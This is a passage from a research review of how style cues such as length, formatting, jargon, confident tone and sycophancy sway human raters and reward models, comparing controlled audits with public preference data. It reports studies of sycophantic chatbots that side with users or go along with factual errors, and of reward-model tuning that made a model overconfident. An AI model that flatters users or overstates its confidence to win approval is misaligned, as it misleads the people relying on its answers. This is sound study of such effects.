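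Two other experiments varied both how certain and how accurate the AI was. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's advice was correct and when the AI was highly certain. Certainty added only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured how far people departed from an AI's verdict that someone was deceptive or truthful. When the AI was very confident that someone was deceptive, people departed from its verdict by an average of 39.5 points if its accuracy was low and 26.4 if it was high. When the AI was indecisive, they departed by 5.8 points if its accuracy was low and 7.9 if it was high. Accuracy seemed to matter mainly for confident verdicts, though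 an indecisive verdict gives people little to depart from.

### Why one cue might change another's effect

The praise experiment fits the idea that how people interpret one cue depends on another. Agreement may look like flattery when the chatbot also compliments the user, but like an honest opinion when its tone is neutral. Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest, but had not tested, that references to a person's job may suit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. They could reject the rival explanation that contextualization weakened the arguments by adding about 21 words, because it added just as many to the warm assistant's answers and did no harm there.

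A strong cue might instead draw attention away from a weak one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations added less to ratings when sources were also present, which fits this idea, but the ceiling on the scale would produce the same pattern. Clicks are a more direct sign of attention. For correct answers, participants clicked on a source 28.2 percent of the time when there was no explanation and 25.0 percent when there was one, a difference that was not quite significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that an AI's observed accuracy affects people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence does. This does not show that accuracy draws attention away from confidence, because both could still have their full effect when they occur together.

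Something like a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every particular judgement, may explain why warmth raised ratings of usefulness by about half a point in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. But a single impression should move all the ratings together, and often they did not move together. Competence had a large effect on trust but no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. In the flood-barrier experiment, persuasion changed without a change in trust.

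A halo also does not produce an interaction by itself, but it can if people's judgements level off or fall as the impression gets stronger. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust and perceived competence rose from critical responses to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the responses became sycophantic. If praise and agreement both push an answer along this curve, praise will help a reserved answer and hurt one that already agrees with everything. An audit that compared only two levels of praise might find either effect.

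The last possibility is that style matters mainly when correctness is hard to check. Two experiments on sycophancy seem to support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 804 people read an AI's response to a quarrel. Participants rated the response's quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when it took the user's side. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), the AI went along with factual errors, and participants came to trust it less. People can look up a fact, but not who was right in a quarrel. However, the experiments also differed in many other ways, so comparing them does not test the interaction. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the AI sounded human or machine-like. They report that the effects of sycophancy held across both styles, but the effects could still have differed in size.

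The experiment with Theta offers a better test because sources let participants check the answers. If the ability to check weakens other cues, an explanation should have been less effective at persuading people to accept a wrong answer when sources were present. In the raw figures, its effect was larger with sources (8.7 points) than without them (4.6 points), but the three-way interaction was not significant. One reason that sources did not weaken the effect may be that participants ignored the links about three quarters of the time. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not, although people who click may be more careful anyway.

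Many people apparently treat a link as a sign of quality without opening it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 Americans, references made people trust AI search results more, and by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. An auditor testing whether checking weakens a cue will therefore have to require or pay raters to check, rather than just make checking possible.

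### When correcting one cue strengthens another

Developers sometimes respond to an audit by correcting the reward model for one cue, but this can affect other cues too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model also got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. Tuning without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

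This can happen even if the cues simply add. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for length and 0.6 for confidence. Suppose also that the language model's longer answers tend to include caveats, so it can write either a long, cautious answer or a short, confident one. The long answer scores 1 and the short one 0.6, so tuning favours the long one. If the developer removes the point for length, the long answer scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.6, so tuning now favours the confident answer even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

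The experiment implies that a developer cannot safely correct for one cue knowing only the size of that cue's effect, because the outcome also depends on what else the reward model rewards and what the language model can easily produce instead. It does not show that raters care more about confidence when answers are short, because it compared trained models using the same rater labels throughout and changed only the penalty.

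The usual tests would not reveal the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure to another cue, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The test set stays the same while tuning moves the model towards other responses. They also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. They advise examining the responses the model produces after optimisation, and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

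### Combinations nobody seems to have tested

None of the human experiments described in this section asked people to choose between two answers whose features varied independently. The audits by Bharadwaj and colleagues collected choices between pairs of answers, but tested only one cue at a time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) jointly estimates how formatting, length and language relate to votes on a French chatbot site, and finds that many of these associations overlap. However, the features were not randomly assigned.

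The most important gap concerns style and correctness. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how much correctness alone affects raters' choices. The researchers took pairs of long factual answers in similar styles and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong date, in one answer of each pair. Three annotators called 18 percent of the pairs ties. When they chose, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8 percent of the time, a lead of about 1.2 logits.

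If effects add, a cue worth more than 1.2 logits would make the average rater prefer the answer with the errors. That threshold might be much higher if confident wording has less effect in a visibly wrong answer, or lower if it stops raters from noticing errors, as the audit by Hosking and colleagues suggests. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors and vary confidence independently, then ask people to choose between the answers. No published experiment seems to have done this for confidence, length, formatting or jargon. Nor does any seem to have varied length and formatting independently in a test of people's choices, though the two often occur together in chatbot answers. Adding up the results of separate audits to predict a real choice therefore assumes that effects add, which these experiments have neither established nor, for preferences, refuted.

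## Do effects found one cue at a time appear in ordinary preference data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of their five cues, they correlated the difference in that cue between two responses with the label recording which one won, both in the edited pairs and in 2,500 ordinary pairs from a data set for training reward models. The correlation for structure was substantially higher in the edited pairs than in the training data, and the correlation for jargon was lower. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the two correlations were about the same.

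They also counted the training pairs in which only one response had a given cue. The structured response won 65.5 percent of these pairs, and the response with jargon won 54.4 percent. In the edited pairs, the majority of raters chose the structured version in about 90 percent of cases and the version with jargon in only 20.9 percent. Structure helped in both settings, but jargon helped slightly in the training data and was a clear disadvantage in the edited pairs.

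Bharadwaj and colleagues offer one plausible reason for the differences. An edit that isolates a cue may make it more noticeable than it is in training data, where it appears alongside many uncontrolled features.

### Did the edits just make the cues more noticeable?

Extra attention to a cue should strengthen raters' existing preference for or against it. The result for structure fits this, but extra attention should turn a slight liking for jargon into a strong dislike only if raters never liked the jargon itself. Technical words may usually appear in more expert answers, so jargon would get credit for that expertise in ordinary pairs and lose it when an edit separates the two. This is the aliasing problem again, and it would produce the reversal even if raters noticed jargon equally in both settings. The results for length and vagueness also fit the attention explanation poorly. Raters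 tended to disfavor both in the edited pairs, so extra attention should have strengthened those correlations too.

Even the result for structure can be explained without assuming that raters paid extra attention to it. The audit's majorities of about 90 percent could come from an effect of 1.4 logits on individual raters, and an effect of that size changes fewer choices when the responses also differ in other ways. If other differences favour the structured response by two logits in half of the ordinary pairs and the other response by two logits in the rest, the structured response wins 97 percent of the first half and 35 percent of the second, or 66 percent overall.

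That is almost exactly the figure in the training data. The match depends on the choice of two logits, which nobody has measured, but the calculation shows that people could value structure equally in both settings and still produce very different win rates.

### Most of the training labels did not come from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in the training data as human choices. The data came from Skywork-Reward, an older collection than the V2 data mentioned in the first section. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled it from seven public data sets, four of which belong to a series called Magpie. The better response in each pair was determined in a different way for each source:

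| Source | Pairs | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's scores for how helpful each response was |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4's judgement |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule about when a model should refuse |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix's annotators as human, but this seems to be wrong for the pairs they used. According to *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the data, GPT-4 assigned the labels used to filter the training set's model-written responses. People labelled a separate test set and checked a sample of 500 training items, where they agreed with GPT-4 on 82 to 95 percent of labels, depending on the type of label. Liu and colleagues then made pairs by rule, ranking a refusal above an answer for harmful prompts and below it for harmless ones, so nobody had to compare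 the two responses.

That leaves HelpSteer2, which makes up 9 percent of the collection. Bharadwaj and colleagues used reward models trained on a slightly smaller version of the collection, with 77,000 pairs. If they drew their 2,500 pairs at random from that version, only about 230 had labels based on human judgement. Those labels came from separate scores for the two responses, whereas the audit's raters chose between responses side by side.

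This leaves little evidence of a conflict over jargon. The people behind those 230 labels could have disliked jargon as much as the audit's raters did, favouring it in only 20.9 percent of the pairs where it differed. The figure for the whole sample would still be 54.4 percent if the automatic labels favoured jargon 58 percent of the time.

Comparing models with models may be fairer. The reward models in the audit chose the version with jargon 47.5 percent of the time, 7 points below the training figure, compared with a gap of more than 33 points for people. For structure, though, the models' rate in the edited pairs was 89.5 percent, so a large gap remains. This comparison is also imperfect, because the audit's reward models were trained on the Skywork data and did not include ArmoRM.

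The prompts differed as well. Maths problems from Magpie make up 36 percent of the full collection and coding another 10 percent, whereas the audit tested jargon and structure on single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Mathematical answers often need technical terms. OffsetBias was designed to counteract biases such as a preference for length. It pairs good responses with ones that look well-formed but contain errors, which weakens any link between looking good and being preferred.

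The figure for jargon is also imprecise. If exactly one of the two responses had jargon in 500 of the 2,500 pairs, the margin of error would be more than 4 points either way, and 54.4 percent would be barely distinguishable from an even split. A count restricted to HelpSteer2 would at least compare people with people, and with over 7,000 pairs it would be large enough to be useful.

### A weaker correlation need not mean a weaker preference

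Even with the same raters and prompts, the correlations would be hard to compare. The edits are meant to change the cue, so nearly every edited pair differs in it, but two ordinary responses may both have headings or both lack them. We can't learn from such pairs whether raters like headings, but including them lowers the correlation.

Take a cue that is either present or absent and equally likely to be in the first or the second response. Let q be the share of pairs in which only one response has the cue, and let p be the share of those pairs that this response wins. Then:

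r = (2p − 1) × √q

To see why, let D be 1 if only the first response has the cue, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 if they match. Let Y be 1 if the first response wins and −1 if the second does. Both average zero when the order is random. The covariance of D and Y is q × (2p − 1), the variance of D is q, and the variance of Y is 1. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations, √q, gives the formula. The table shows the results for the two win rates from the Skywork sample.

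| Share of pairs that differ (q) | r for structure (p = 65.5%) | r for jargon (p = 54.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| A fifth | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The preference for structure is the same in every row, but the correlation falls by more than half from the first row to the last. If the audit's majority preference of about 90 percent for structure held in a collection where only a fifth of pairs differed in structure, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.36.

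For the same reason, similar correlations can come from different preferences. A correlation of −0.3 means that the response with the cue wins 35 percent of the time if all pairs differ on the cue, but 26 percent of the time if 40 percent of pairs do. The similar correlations for vagueness and sycophancy are therefore weak evidence that preferences were the same in both settings. This is less of a problem for length, since two responses are almost never equally long. The win rate p is a better basis for comparison because it does not depend on how many pairs differ.

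### What votes on chatbot sites show

Public chatbot sites provide a much larger body of human choices. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one. In 2024, the research group LMSYS, which ran the site, wanted to know whether some models ranked highly because of their style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

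P(A over B) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ · z)

Here z contains the features (the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists), and γ contains their weights. LMSYS divided each difference by the two responses' total to make it relative. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and, using different sets of them, fitted the formula to users' votes.

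| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the common scale is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its rival wins 56 percent of otherwise even contests, while an answer with a similar difference in lists wins only 51 percent. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists more than tripled because answers with more lists tend to be longer, so that weight also reflected the effect of length.

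Arena's voters favoured longer answers, whereas the audit's raters leaned towards shorter ones. Both groups favoured formatting, but its effect in Arena was much smaller once the formula included length. The two formatting estimates are not quite equivalent because the audit compared a structured answer with a plain one, while LMSYS counted formatting elements. The LMSYS estimate therefore also depends on whether, for example, answers with five lists did better than answers with four.

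The formula gives each model its own strength, so length does not look attractive just because a generally better model also generally writes more. But a model's longest answers may be the ones with the most substance, and its overall strength does not account for that. The formula can also hide a cue's effect, because if a model used lists in every answer, whatever the lists gained would become part of its estimated strength.

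The adjustments had a large effect on the rankings at the time. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of its Bradley-Terry ratings, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. The ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), so outsiders can test other sets of features.

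A later extension, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added emojis and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that obliges. A preference for following instructions can therefore look like a preference for a very negative tone.

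Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users, mid-conversation, to compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. In a regression similar to Arena's, users favoured longer answers and richer formatting, as Arena's users did. More surprisingly, they also favoured answers that took longer to load.

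Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain all three results. Few people would say they enjoy waiting, so most readers will look for another explanation of loading time's positive effect. The length and formatting estimates come from the same regression, but may get less scrutiny because they are easier to believe.

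### Finding cues without choosing them first

Arena and Scale AI chose which features to count. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts features from the data, then tests whether they predict the labels. The method has three steps.

First, the researchers convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active per pair. Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature's values well enough. Third,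 they use a regression to estimate how each feature relates to the labels, holding the difference in response length constant.

The first two steps, which don't use the labels, identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. These are the ways the paired responses differ, so the labels could reveal a preference about them. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the features that predict which response wins.

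An audit might correctly find that people dislike refusals, but this would predict very little about a data set in which hardly any pair contains one. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses varied in different ways. PRISM's came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses that were meant to reflect diverse values. Their style was fairly consistent, but they differed in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of attitude.

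Formatting and refusals are both common in Arena's data. Headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusals with one 31 points lower. Movva and colleagues describe such figures as the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when its rival does. On that description, a formatted response would beat an unformatted but otherwise evenly matched one about 60 percent of the time. A formula in their appendix implies a comparison with pairs that don't differ in the feature, which would make it 69 percent. Either figure is considerably smaller than the audit of structure found, though in the same direction.

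The formatting feature occurs in 45 percent of Arena's data and the refusal feature in 16 percent. If these are the shares of pairs that differ, and the first description of the win rates is right, the correlation formula gives about 0.13 for formatting and −0.12 for refusals. These correlations are almost equally strong, although a refusal lowers a response's win rate far more than formatting raises it.

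### The same feature can help in one data set and hurt in another

Movva and colleagues used a language model to check for the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five collections. Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers were favoured in all five, but many other features were favoured in some collections and disfavoured in others. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Arena and on Reddit, where the "responses" are people's comments and the labels come from upvotes, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, an early data set from the AI company Anthropic. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Arena's voters favoured an informal tone, which had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM.

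Confidence also had mixed effects. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or avoided the question had a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, definite, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, responses that stated definite opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. This may be because PRISM's raters often discussed religion and abortion, where a confident opinion is very different from a confident statement of fact.

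The collections differ in their raters, prompts, instructions and responses, so the reversals can't be attributed to any one of these. But because the effects reverse, no single audit could have predicted their direction in every collection. For example, an audit in which raters liked jokes would have predicted the effect in Arena but not in HH-RLHF, where jokes had the opposite effect.

Interactions between features may also explain some of the variation. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with extra information about length, refusals, toxicity and how closely the response matched the prompt. They report that each feature had a weak effect alone but combinations influenced what the models learned. This is evidence about reward models more than about raters, but a regression that adds up the effects of separate features, as Arena's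 does, would miss such combinations.

### Why ordinary data are not a gold standard either

Cues are not randomly assigned in real preference data, so a regression's estimate for a cue also includes the effect of any unmeasured quality that comes with it. When a regression on real votes disagrees with an audit, the fact that its data are natural is therefore not enough reason to trust it over the audit.

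Suppose that extra words put readers off and lower a response's score by 0.3 logits, but longer answers also tend to have better content, which raises it by 0.55 logits. A regression that measures length but not content quality would show an effect of +0.25 for length, about the same as LMSYS found. An audit that adds words without improving the content would show an effect of −0.3. Both results would be correct for their own comparisons, and Arena voters and the audit's raters could have identical tastes. LMSYS gives the similar example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which is likely to be both longer and better.

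Unmeasured quality can also hide an effect. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.4 logits to raters' preference for an answer, but the confident answers in a dataset tend to have worse content, which subtracts 0.4 logits. The estimated effect of tone would be zero, and a developer might conclude that raters ignore it. If the next model's confident answers no longer had worse content, tone would appear to matter.

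In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues suggested that the raters may have been penalising irrelevance, because sustainability seemed unrelated to what the user had asked. This is more likely than indifference to the environment, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

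Correctness is especially hard to account for. Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those choices and the embeddings they used are unlikely to capture it. This makes the effects of style easier to see, but it excludes many of the cases that matter most in audits of confidence, where a persuasive tone competes with a factual error. Their features also leave much unexplained. On average, predictions from these features improved on chance by 67 percent as much as a reward model's predictions of the same labels.

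However, researchers can sometimes improve a reward model without knowing exactly why raters preferred one response to another. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it influenced the raters. In some Arena pairs, one model had refused a harmful request and users had voted for the other model's answer. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent.

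LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's later work on tone was still observational. Until someone runs such randomised trials on a large scale, the best available evidence comes from checking whether audits and ordinary data show effects in the same direction.

### The comparison, cue by cue

The table counts an agreement or a conflict only where the ordinary data come from human judgements, so it cannot rely on the Skywork sample. For confident tone, the experimental evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, who changed much more than tone and collected scores instead of choices. For vagueness, three of the audit's authors were the only judges, and the ordinary data concern direct, concrete answers, which are not exactly the opposite of vague ones.

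| Cue | Experiments | Ordinary preference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Strong preference for it | Preference for it on Arena and in Scale AI's application, and in all five collections that Movva and colleagues compared | Agreement on direction, but a smaller effect in ordinary data |
| Length | Lean towards shorter responses | Preference for longer responses on Arena and in Scale AI's application | Conflict, possibly because longer responses have better content |
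| Vagueness | Preference for specific responses | Preference for direct, concrete answers in all five collections | Tentative agreement on direction |
| Confident tone | Slightly higher scores for assertive responses, lowest for cautious ones | Definite answers do better on Reddit and in HH-RLHF; definite opinions do worse in PRISM | Agreement in two collections, conflict in one |
| Jargon | Strong dislike | Slight preference in the Skywork sample, mostly from automatic labels | No usable comparison |
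| Sycophancy | Even split | Similar correlation in the Skywork sample; a critical stance helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment | No usable comparison |
| Refusal | No single-factor audit | Dislike on Arena; preference for refusing violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF | No usable comparison |

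## Do different groups of raters respond to the same cues?

The Prolific workers who leaned towards shorter responses were paid to judge a few answers to questions that researchers had chosen, whereas the Arena users who favoured longer ones are volunteers who vote on answers to their own questions. If such groups value cues differently, a well-run audit of one group can still mislead a developer whose labels come from another.

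### Who does the judging

The audits by Hosking et al. and Bharadwaj et al. used Prolific workers. Some training labels come from people with far more practice. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had labelled the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ranked several responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts, or thousands of comparisons per person. OpenAI had selected them partly for how well their rankings agreed with its own researchers' rankings. In PRISM, crowdworkers rated answers to their own prompts, typically in six conversations. In MultiPref, a public data set of 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair.

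Outsiders often can't tell which kind of rater shaped a particular model. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had no information about who labelled the preference data for three openly available models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google. Jha also notes that HelpSteer2, the human-labelled part of the Skywork collection, doesn't include annotator identities, so outsiders can't check whether a few busy raters produced most of a cue's apparent effect in that dataset.

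### Experts, crowdworkers and users on the same answers

Jha used MultiPref to test whether experts and crowdworkers pick the same winners. The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels to 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

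Expertise may not explain all of this. Across the whole data set, the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time, so another two experts would sometimes have contradicted the first two, though two experts per pair are too few to show how often. The averages were much more stable than the individual labels. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points, and both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. A cue's average effect might be similarly stable, but Jha compared whole chatbots, not cues.

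A second comparison is relevant to the audit of vagueness, in which three of the paper's authors were the only judges. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its authors and recruited experts judged some of the same pairs of answers. In the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. Again, an unknown part of this disagreement is due to chance.

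Groups may also differ in how much of a cue they see in the same text. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that, in one data set of emotional support conversations, crowdworkers found a strong expression of understanding in 50 percent of conversations and experts in 20 percent. An audit of empathetic wording might give different results with experts simply because they count less of it as empathetic.

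*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared outsiders' scores with those of the original users. About nine Prolific workers scored each answer in 100 pairs from PRISM. On a 100-point scale, their scores averaged within half a point of the users' scores. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the workers could have scored some answers higher than the users did and others lower, and those differences would cancel out in the average.

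The two groups at least agree on the direction of the length effect. Outsiders gave longer texts higher scores, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found the same among PRISM's original users. This helps explain the conflict between the length audit and Arena. Because Prolific workers also favour longer answers when the answers are ordinary ones, the audit's raters more likely favoured shorter text because the pairs were edited than because the raters were paid crowdworkers. However, scoring answers is not quite the same task as choosing between them.

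### Age, country and personality

The largest demographic comparison is Prolific's own HUMAINE project. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and pick the better one. Rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 or over.

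But participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people were not judging the same answers. Older people may have asked about topics Magistral handles less well. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. So the rankings don't show that age changes the value of any particular cue.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did hold the answers constant. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers, all generated by language models, to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers curated three of the four answers to differ in values, for example in how traditional or secular they were. Preferences varied widely within each country, with sizeable groups leaning each way, so a rater's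 country is a poor guide to their preferences, at least where answers differ in values. The same project produced the Community Alignment data set, in which more than 2,500 prompts have ten or more annotators each, making it well suited to comparing how groups react to style in identical answers.

Evidence on personality is very thin. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, report that agreeable people favoured an authoritative style and neurotic people disfavoured it. But they tested six traits against nine style features with only ten participants and 162 usable choices, and they call the study preliminary.

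### How much Arena's users differ

Labels such as "expert" or "over 55" capture only some of the differences between people. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much Arena's users differ, whatever the reason. They used 128,317 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025, covering 105 models. Voters could pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both.

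For each answer, the researchers recorded 13 features of style and had a language model, GLM 5.2, score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then extended the usual choice formula so that every user has their own tastes. In simplified form:

utility = (user's tastes × style features) + value of the model − w × L(accuracy score)

L is the loss from inaccuracy, which is zero for a score of 10 and grows as the score falls. The weight w is how much a particular user cares about that loss. Tastes for style are normally distributed, so a user may like or dislike a feature, but w cannot be negative. The full version also lets tastes vary with the prompt.

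Accuracy had the largest effect on votes. For a user with average tastes, an answer scoring 7 for accuracy would beat an otherwise identical answer scoring 3 in 73 percent of contests. Small errors mattered much less, since a perfect answer would beat one scoring 7 only 57 percent of the time. Judged accuracy had no influence on the votes of an estimated 16 percent of users.

That last figure depends on the rule that w cannot be negative. Without the rule, the formula fits the votes just as well and implies that 10 percent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A user who cares about accuracy could also get a weight of zero by rejecting answers because of errors that GLM 5.2 missed. When a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample, it put fewer than half of the answers that GLM 5.2 had scored as middling in the same band.

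For several style features, users differed from one another far more than the average suggests. The first two columns of numbers are in logits. Length is per standard deviation, and the other features are present or absent.

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Users who prefer the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 58% |
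| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 54% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Assertive wording | −0.05 | 0.41 | 45% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 37% |

The last column is calculated from the fitted normal curves, not from a count of people. By these estimates, nearly everyone likes longer answers, but users are almost evenly split over links and feel strongly about them. When two answers are otherwise equally matched, a user whose taste for links is one standard deviation above average picks the answer with a link 81 percent of the time, while a user one standard deviation below average picks it 17 percent of the time. Assertive wording, the feature closest to the confident tone tested in audits, also has an average effect near zero, with some users liking it and others disliking it.

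The analysis treats every vote as coming from a different person, so the researchers had to infer the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of votes. Suppose one answer is a logit better than its rival before links are considered, which would give it 73 percent of votes. If it also has a link, and half of users add 1.5 logits for the link while the other half subtract 1.5, it wins only 65 percent. When just one answer has a link, strong, opposed tastes for links therefore make other qualities count for less. But the same drop would occur if each user liked links on some occasions and disliked them on others. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations, so "16 percent of users" may partly be a share of occasions rather than of people.

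### What an average near zero can hide

An audit could easily miss a split like the one over links. Suppose half of the raters value a cue at +1.5 logits and the other half at −1.5, and the two versions are otherwise equal. The first half choose the version with the cue 82 percent of the time and the second half 18 percent. Together they choose that version 50 percent of the time, as if nobody had noticed the cue. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would learn from these labels to give the cue no weight, although every rater cares about it.

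The result also depends on how many raters of each kind the auditor happens to recruit:

| Raters who like the cue | Share of choices for the version with the cue |
|---|---|
| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% |

If half of an auditor's raters like a cue and half dislike it, the auditor would report no effect. A developer would then find a substantial effect in a pool where 70 percent of raters like the cue, even though no individual's taste had changed.

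Adding raters to each pair would not reveal whether raters are indifferent to a cue or divided over it. If the auditor draws three raters at random for every pair, their votes will look like coin tosses in either case. The difference appears only when the same rater's choices are compared across pairs. A rater with a strong taste for or against the cue would treat it the same way in two separate pairs about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an indifferent rater. The audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues had at most three pairs per rater, so its even split over sycophancy could reflect either indifference or division.

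### Do individual tastes last?

Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with the estimated tastes to measure how much the differences between Arena users matter. For 53 percent of the simulated users, the best single model was not the one that was best for the average user. A system that knew each user's tastes and chose among ten models' answers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average, 65 percent of the time. A system that knew only the prompt beat it 54 percent of the time. Telling Gemini what the user liked worked about as well as choosing among the ten, at 68 percent, though 42 percent of that gain in utility came from links. All these comparisons were decided by the fitted formula rather than by real people's votes, and they assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next.

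That assumption can be tested directly with PRISM, because its participants each had several conversations. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people and found lasting differences in how much people valued length, lists and the absence of refusals. The average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If preferences for length are normally distributed, about 9 percent of participants prefer shorter answers, as on Arena. But for most features, tastes varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

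Information about the person also did little to help predict their choices. A formula with the same weights for everyone put 65.8 percent of new pairs in the right order, and the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. This is partly because six conversations are too few to measure anyone's tastes. Chen and colleagues simulated raters with real, lasting differences and recovered their individual tastes just as poorly. What people had written did help a little, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

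### Seeing the same cue and valuing it differently

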